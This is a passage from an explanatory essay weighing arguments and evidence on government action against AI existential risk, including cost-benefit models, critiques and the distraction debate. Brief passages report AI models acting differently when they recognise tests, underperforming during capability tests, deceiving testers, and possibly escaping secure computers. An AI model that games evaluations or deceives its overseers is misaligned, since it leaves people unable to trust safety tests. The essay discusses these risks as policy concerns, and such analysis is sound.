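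Several of the forecasts about dates can't be judged yet. Russell's forecast period has ended, and he was right under a demanding definition of general AI, since by late 2025 agents still failed at longer tasks that skilled people can do. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036. Cotton-Barratt reported that experts saw a 10% chance of general AI arriving in the 2020s, which have three years left. If it doesn't arrive by then, that won't show the experts were wrong, because they thought it was much more likely not to.

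In February 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026). Those dates are close to those Cotton-Barratt gave MPs ten years earlier. Lord Ranger didn't name a survey, so his remark is better evidence of what legislators were hearing than of what experts thought. Jennings's assurance could be proved wrong at any time, but it can't be confirmed while the people who were in that committee room are still alive.

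## The argument for acting now, premise by premise

Felten and Bostrom couldn't both be right about how soon AI might become general, but a government can have a reason to act without knowing the date. The usual argument for acting now has five premises:

1. The possible loss is vast or irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Action can lower that probability.
4. The action has to start before the danger is plain.
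5. Current effort falls short.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has a reason to want governments to do more, but the premises don't settle whether that means a research grant or a treaty.

### How much there is to lose

Bostrom counts everyone who might be born while the Earth stays habitable. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity has been in unusual danger since it built nuclear weapons, but could have a very long future if it survives this period.

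David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects to the arithmetic in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argues that people who think each century is very dangerous should expect a short future, which makes saving this century less valuable. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average. If governments halve the risk for this century only, the average rises to 4.5. If the risk is instead 1% in every century, halving it for this century raises the average from 99 centuries to 99.5, which is also a gain of half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century on average. That is an enormous benefit, but far smaller than the trillions of future lives some advocates count.

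The usual reply, which Ord shares, is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in each later one, halving this century's risk adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that advocates have given good reasons to expect such a steep and lasting fall in risk. Some advocates expect a well-controlled superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers, but this makes the astronomical stakes depend on another uncertain forecast about AI.

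Thorstad makes a related point in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). Cutting the chance that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point would require the risk to stay extremely low in almost every century, and no government can arrange that by acting in one of them.

His objections don't apply to an argument based on the eight billion people alive now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which ignores distant generations, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

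This version of the first premise is better for a minister, who can defend it to voters with no particular concern for people born thousands of years from now. But because it leaves out future generations, work on AI risk has to compete for funding on the same terms as work on pandemics and nuclear war.

### Estimates of the probability

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard such estimates. In their newsletter article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify one to a sceptic.

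No past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can't estimate its probability the way insurers estimate the risk of a car accident, from records of many similar drivers. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither reveals much about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Forecasters can instead rely on a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer the large ones are. AI risk depends on technology and government, which nobody can model this way.

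That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a long tournament in which experts tried to persuade each other, high and low estimates differed by a factor of at least 100. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that her estimate is reliable here. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster ten thousandfold. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from track records that she was the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

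Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and then spend their careers among others who agree. They acknowledge that forecasters also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible way to assess a proposed ban, but it makes their essay a poor guide to whether the risk is low.

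Their political objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An advocate could reply that people who think the risk is high can also reasonably object to companies exposing them to it.

Policymakers who refuse to use a probability can still act as though they had one. A minister who turns down a cheap measure that she expects to halve the risk is acting as though the risk is tiny, even if she never writes down a number. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would increase existential risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. He was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

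In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced system does immense harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty.

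In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the contrast. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, so that risk is hardly well measured. The group also compares the dismissal of speculative risks to the view some people held in early March 2020 that a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about. Such examples are easy to choose in hindsight, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Still, Covid-19 is enough to show that a lack of firm evidence of danger is not evidence of safety.

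Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the risk. They don't show that the risk is negligible, which refuting the second premise would require. Their critique matters most for expensive policies, where the choice can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

### Resilience or restriction

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, supports the third premise. It lists problems that research could address, such as how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers and how to see what happens inside a model. These are sensible targets, though listing them doesn't show that money will solve them.

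Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments can reduce the dangers of AI, but disagree with much of the safety movement about how. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is like electricity or the internet, which can transform society over decades. After someone invents a better AI method, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

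Slow adoption would give people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would immediately shut it down, so nobody would later put a similar system in charge of anything important. They accept that a system might deceive its testers, but see this as an engineering problem that better AI can help solve.

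They therefore prefer to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. For example, a government could guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism by screening synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether a terrorist gets help from a chatbot or a textbook. They also list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

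They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They expect such limits to fail because the methods for building AI are widely known and costs keep falling. If a few companies held all the best models, one leak or hidden flaw could affect everybody.

Some measures can't suit both views of AI. Freely available models give defenders better tools if AI is a normal technology, but they might make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and would promote such models cautiously and be ready to change course.

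The AI Futures Project thinks "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the wrong users when it predicts that AI will spread slowly. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, which can adopt their own models at once and use them to build better ones. The group also thinks ordinary security would fail against a hostile superintelligence, just as good passwords don't protect an intelligence agency from employees who are spies.

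The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Tests and filters may be enough for an AI that is no better at planning than its operators. The AI Futures Project agrees that they would help at that stage but doubts that AI will remain at that level.

Two responses in 2026 accepted part of the "normal" view. *AI is not normal technology* argued that AI's gradual early effects don't imply that it resembles past technologies, but suggested that the policy conclusions may be right anyway, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't risk slowing down its defences. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson praised the 2025 essay and agreed that growth and employment looked normal so far. He was more worried about safety, because general-purpose systems can develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't foresee.

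Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempt to limit the spread of encryption software, which it abandoned before encryption became the basis of online banking. They think nonproliferation would delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities by only a few months. They don't reject every restriction, though, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

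The Hugging Face attack fits poorly with part of their case, since in 2025 they expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and this one arose in an internal test. But OpenAI regained control, so the episode is compatible with their view that people can find and repair failures. It is a reason to pay attention to both the development and the use of AI, as governments do with aircraft. An analysis in Lawfare points out that US officials approve a new plane before it flies and also decide who may fly it and how airlines must maintain it.

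Governments might make things worse. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups and have little reason to care about the long term. This is a serious objection to giving officials wide powers over AI, but a much weaker objection to funding research, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money.

### Acting before the danger is plain

The fourth premise faces the evidence dilemma, which is that governments may write bad rules if they act early and risk disaster if they wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, said that AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. An official who read that could fairly conclude that there was no emergency.

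She could not conclude that a clear warning would come before one. According to the same report, models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is misleading evidence that it is safe, and more tests of that kind won't help.

Waiting is sensible when the evidence will improve and there will still be time to use it. Both were true for astronomers watching the asteroid 2024 YR4, since each new observation narrowed the range of its possible paths and they knew the date of the possible impact. With AI, nobody knows when a catastrophe might happen, and the evidence might get harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

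To make early action less burdensome, Bengio and his colleagues suggest that governments write rules in advance that take effect only when AI reaches particular levels of capability, and that relax if progress slows. If the dangerous capabilities never arrive, companies lose little. The scheme needs tests that detect those capabilities, so it would fail if a model performed below its real ability during testing.

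A government can also prepare without passing any restrictions. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the capacity to govern AI now. It assumes a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, deep uncertainty about what such systems could do, and an unavoidable need for some government oversight. A regulator that had already hired engineers could respond in weeks to a problem that would otherwise take it years to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government, so people can support this step whether or not they expect superintelligence.

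*AI as Normal Technology* is more sceptical about preparing for systems far beyond today's. It argues that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly regret not acting decades earlier, citing climate change, federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. Those examples support acting on a trend that people can already see, but they are less useful for choosing precautions against a machine that doesn't exist. Some precautions people would have taken against superintelligence in 2000 would surely look useless now.

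### Whether current effort falls short

Ord observed in 2020 that humanity spent more on ice cream each year than on making sure its own technologies didn't destroy it. Bengio and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

The small shares in these comparisons don't prove a shortfall. People also spend more on ice cream than on deflecting asteroids, and that might be right if astronomers already have enough telescopes. As Soares argued about the Asilomar principle, the amount worth spending depends on what more money would achieve. Counts of safety papers may also miss useful work by companies, which try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

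In slides for a talk on the "normal" view, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." His 2026 essay with Kapoor is more pessimistic about governments. They call the policy response on resilience underwhelming, and complain that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it, and they think the US government is bad at this.

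So two of the best-known critics of the argument support the fifth premise, at least for the measures they favour. Some people accept that more work is needed but give it lower priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), for example, puts more urgent harms from AI first.

### A cost-benefit illustration

The first three premises can be turned into a simple calculation. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price at which anybody would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

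For example, if there are 340 million Americans and each life is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. A policy's expected benefit is that total multiplied by the risk that AI kills everyone, and then by the share of the risk that the policy removes.

| Starting risk | Share of the risk removed | Value of the policy | Compared with one year of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
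| 1% | a tenth | $3.4 trillion | about 12% |
| 0.1% | a tenth | $340 billion | about 1.2% |
| 1% | a thousandth | $34 billion | about 0.12% |

The risk and the effectiveness of the policy matter equally, because the calculation multiplies them. The value of a life matters too, but people disagree about it much less. Going from $5 million to $15 million triples the answer, whereas forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 or more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk a given policy would remove.

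By the same calculation, a government that rejects a $1 billion programme it believes would remove a thousandth of the risk is acting as though the risk is below about 0.03%. It may have other reasons, such as a principle about freedom. More likely, a government that refuses doubts the programme would reduce the risk that much, and answering that doubt requires evidence about the programme.

Readers have three reasons to distrust the exact totals. People's willingness to pay to avoid small individual risks may be a poor guide to the value of preventing everyone's death at once. The totals leave out foreigners and future generations, which makes them too low on most moral views. They also leave out any benefits people lose because of the policy, so they are better suited to judging a research grant than a ban.

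### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

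In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing risk. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everybody or it doesn't. Society should keep moving money into prevention until another dollar would do as much good if people simply consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to prevention, and δ is the risk of extinction. The term v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

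For his main results, Jones assumes that the risk starts at 1%, that half of it cannot be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That result counts only people alive today. When Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one, the best share of GDP to spend rises to 29.5%.

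He then runs the model ten million times with different assumptions, including starting risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs, and it is at least 1% in about 65% of them. In a third of the runs, the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. It is also zero at a starting risk of 0.1% with his other main assumptions unchanged.

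The large percentages in this version of the paper, from March 2025, are inconsistent with its own value of a life. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model includes ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when comparing that loss with the value of a life.

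Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces the best budget to zero. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 a person. At that rate, even the first dollar would cost more than it was worth. Jones's figures are therefore not good evidence that governments should spend 8% or 16% of GDP on AI safety.

They are not good evidence for spending nothing either, because the answer now depends almost entirely on his assumption about effectiveness, which is a guess. On that assumption, the first $29 billion, or a thousandth of a year's GDP, would remove only about one part in 3,000 of the risk. The first few billion could reduce the risk by far more if they paid for a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, or they could achieve nothing. That uncertainty alone would make research into which safety measures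 work valuable, and such research is one of the few things that Narayanan and Kapoor, Bengio and the AI Futures Project could all support.

The starting risk is also hard to measure because Jones defines it as the risk if society makes no effort to reduce it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay points out that AI has no clear baseline of this kind. An asteroid stays on course if people do nothing, but companies will always do some work to make AI controllable, because uncontrollable products don't sell. Two forecasters could give very different figures just because they imagine different amounts of ordinary safety work.

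Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, so his model can't show whether a slowdown would be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, which he summarises, he examined what risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Placing a high value on life is therefore a reason both to spend more on safety and to worry about delaying AI that could cure diseases.

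## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the extinction debate say the talk itself does harm, even before any government acts on it. Because attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, they argue, focusing on a speculative disaster takes resources away from the people AI harms today.

### The distraction objection

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded that week in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They said the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" of AI, in which they included the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies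 to machines. They wanted regulation that requires companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that holds them responsible for what their products do.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender listed problems such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through software that manages workers.

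The journal *Nature* gave the objection its most influential platform in June 2023, with an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In passages quoted by the philosopher Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial also claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

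An essay in Noema suggested that talk of extinction could distract from present harms because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what the attention is taken from. Someone who reads about extinction might otherwise have read about facial recognition, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football. She might also become curious about AI and read about facial recognition next.

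Even proof that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would not show that the shift is a mistake. A hospital may be right to move nurses from minor injuries to the emergency ward, even though patients with minor injuries also need care. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also have to think that the risk is very small, or that nobody can know enough about it to act. *Nature*'s editors assumed something like this when they contrasted existential risk with "actual risks".

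Price objects to that assumption. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests that the risk from AI that could kill everyone should, very roughly, be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million. People who want to dismiss the risk therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to study it. This is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda. It helps much less in deciding how much of the agenda extinction should take up, and it does not answer the editors' claim about technology firms.

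*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues more carefully that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It says that if signatories of the 2023 extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Signatories could answer that a danger ten years away is urgent if the precautions take ten years, so the argument again depends on the premise about acting early.

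The objection contains three testable claims: that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, crowds those harms out of the news and politics, and diverts money and laws from them.

### Public worry

The best evidence on public worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

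The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

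The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time, and they mostly didn't:

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated about immediate risks | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
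|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | same | likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | same | capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | same | impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
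| June 2024 | same | likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses, and only the February rise has an adjusted P value below 0.05.

The fall in May is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The June experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it. The true effect on perceived impact in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in May. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

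In June, people in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, which is strange if existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, without comparing the items.

The distraction objection is about how people weigh one risk against another, but participants rated each kind of risk separately. The experiments also tested the effect of seeing five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers balanced the group by ideology and gender, but it was not a random sample of either country.

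Hoes is careful in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response from a writer who takes existential risk seriously, goes too far when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or lost jobs.

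Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction does little to get people to act, and probably does little to distract them from present harms.

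### News coverage and political attention

Little of the news about AI's dangers concerns existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, from outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% covered existential risks. Half covered societal risks such as job losses and election deception, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, most coverage of present harms would have remained.

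The exact percentage is uncertain. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared, and they relied on an AI model that often disagreed with human coders about how to classify a harm. A count of articles also gives a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. More importantly, the total combines almost three years of coverage, so it can't show whether the warnings of spring 2023 crowded out coverage of present harms. Testing that would require comparing coverage of those harms before and after the warnings, and allowing for the surge of interest in ChatGPT.

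*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team of Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, put 20% of US articles in the category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This larger figure could mislead people, because the category includes both warnings of extinction and stories about chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite Google search trends in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. The trends count against a collapse of interest, but they can't show whether it would have grown faster otherwise. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral review.)

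The paper also argues that extinction talk is unlikely to explain why executives are so prominent in AI policy. Rich companies have long dominated debates about their own products, and tobacco and energy firms usually did so by playing down the risks. A company that wanted less regulation would be taking a risk by frightening people about its own technology. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to *Nature*'s editors, because a firm might be willing to discuss rules for future systems if that postponed rules for the ones it already sells.

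The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 gives the objection some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think an international meeting will naturally choose global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That may be why the organisers chose those subjects, but the choice still left only one of these roundtables for people who wanted ministers to discuss discrimination.

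*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that harms already on record can get too little notice because of the agendas that dominate AI governance. They call this a "visibility gap". The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't rule this out, because an experiment on individuals doesn't show how institutions set their agendas or whose expertise they seek.

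### Money and laws

Some groups that work on present harms received more money after extinction became a prominent topic. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten US foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public.

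These grants show that funding for those two groups did not collapse immediately. They are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because foundations can take months to decide on a grant and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction statement. There is no good count of how much public and private money has gone to each kind of risk over time, so the claim about funding remains largely untested. Separately, private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to the success of ChatGPT rather than fear of extinction.

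The early record of American lawmaking on AI doesn't fit the objection well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses alongside larger risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, arguing in part that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and neither shows how much time legislative staff spent on each subject.

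Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. People who care most about current harms might want developers to spend their time removing bias and abuse from training data. On some accounts of existential risk, that work would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Experts are less divided on this question than they can appear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists each chose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks. Between 21% and 24% chose each of the next four, which were concentration of power, disinformation, loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former Biden adviser, said the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study thought both present harms and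 uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

Researchers have tried to give such agreement a firmer basis. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that technology can be strongly path dependent, meaning that choices made now may limit later ones. If hospitals and police forces get used to buying AI systems that no outsider may inspect, a future regulator will find it harder to demand access to a far more dangerous system. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Present harms and extinction risk are connected in this way, but the best policy for one may not help with the other.

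In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular decision, as two judges may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Stix and Maas see this as a stopgap for when action is urgent and deeper agreement is a long way off. They also warn that a sloppy agreement might hide the dispute. For example, everyone can endorse "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" because it doesn't commit them to anything.

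The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between existential risk and present harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden, overwhelming catastrophe. She adds accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, normally called ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, deepfakes might erode trust in elections while automated hacking weakens banks and power companies, until a crisis that a healthy society would have survived causes permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing AI could affect the risk from other sources that researchers had already identified.

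If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. But her hypothesis needs evidence that the harms compound faster than people can repair them, and societies have recovered from a great deal of harm. It is also a strange reason to help someone the police arrested because of a faulty face match, since he deserves help whether or not his case brings civilisation nearer to a threshold.

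### Audits and a ban on superintelligence

Independent audits are a good candidate for the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe. Gebru and her colleagues want companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results, and an outside auditor could check both. People worried about loss of control want outsiders to test whether a model deceives its operators. Both kinds of audit need a law that gives auditors access and stops companies from choosing lenient ones. The case for audits is stronger because an inspectorate that started with hiring software would already have staff and legal powers if more dangerous systems arrived.

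The agreement is harder to maintain when someone has to write the auditors' instructions. Testing a model for racial bias in lending requires different data and specialists from testing whether it can escape a secure computer, and an auditor with 1,000 hours has to divide them between the two. Hate speech in a language none of the auditors reads could go unnoticed under either programme. Audits can serve both aims, but only if the law specifies tests for both and somebody pays for them. Otherwise, critics can still object that testing for extinction risks takes auditors' time away from present harms.

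People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms would find it much harder to agree on a ban on superintelligence. A ban would do nothing for a worker whose scheduling software underpays her, and people who regard "powerful digital minds" as imaginary have little reason to want a legislature to use its time forbidding them. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't make agreement easier, because a ban could leave in place all the ordinary systems that drive accumulative risk. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger of extinction might still support a ban to break up the power of large AI companies. But she would want it to constrain what they are building now, and a ban that takes effect only at superintelligence might not.

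Supporters therefore have to defend a ban mainly on the probability of a decisive catastrophe and the chance that the ban would prevent it. If they are right about both, the ban is worth the legislative time it takes from other AI laws. If the risk is negligible, people with present grievances lose out even if the ban takes up only a few months of that time.

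## Open letters, warnings and resignations

The pause letter that Gebru and her colleagues criticised in 2023 is one of five main open letters about advanced AI. The signatories of the first, in 2015, asked only for research. Ten years later some of them, including Stuart Russell, wanted a ban on superintelligence.

| Date | Request | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on how to get AI's benefits while avoiding its "pitfalls" | Over 150 people at first, including Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders | Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants |
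| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies couldn't arrange one quickly | Russell, Musk, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others | No leading developer announced such a pause |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" | Over 100 AI professors, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and said his government was looking at it "very carefully" |
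| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 people at launch, including Russell, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | By November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban |
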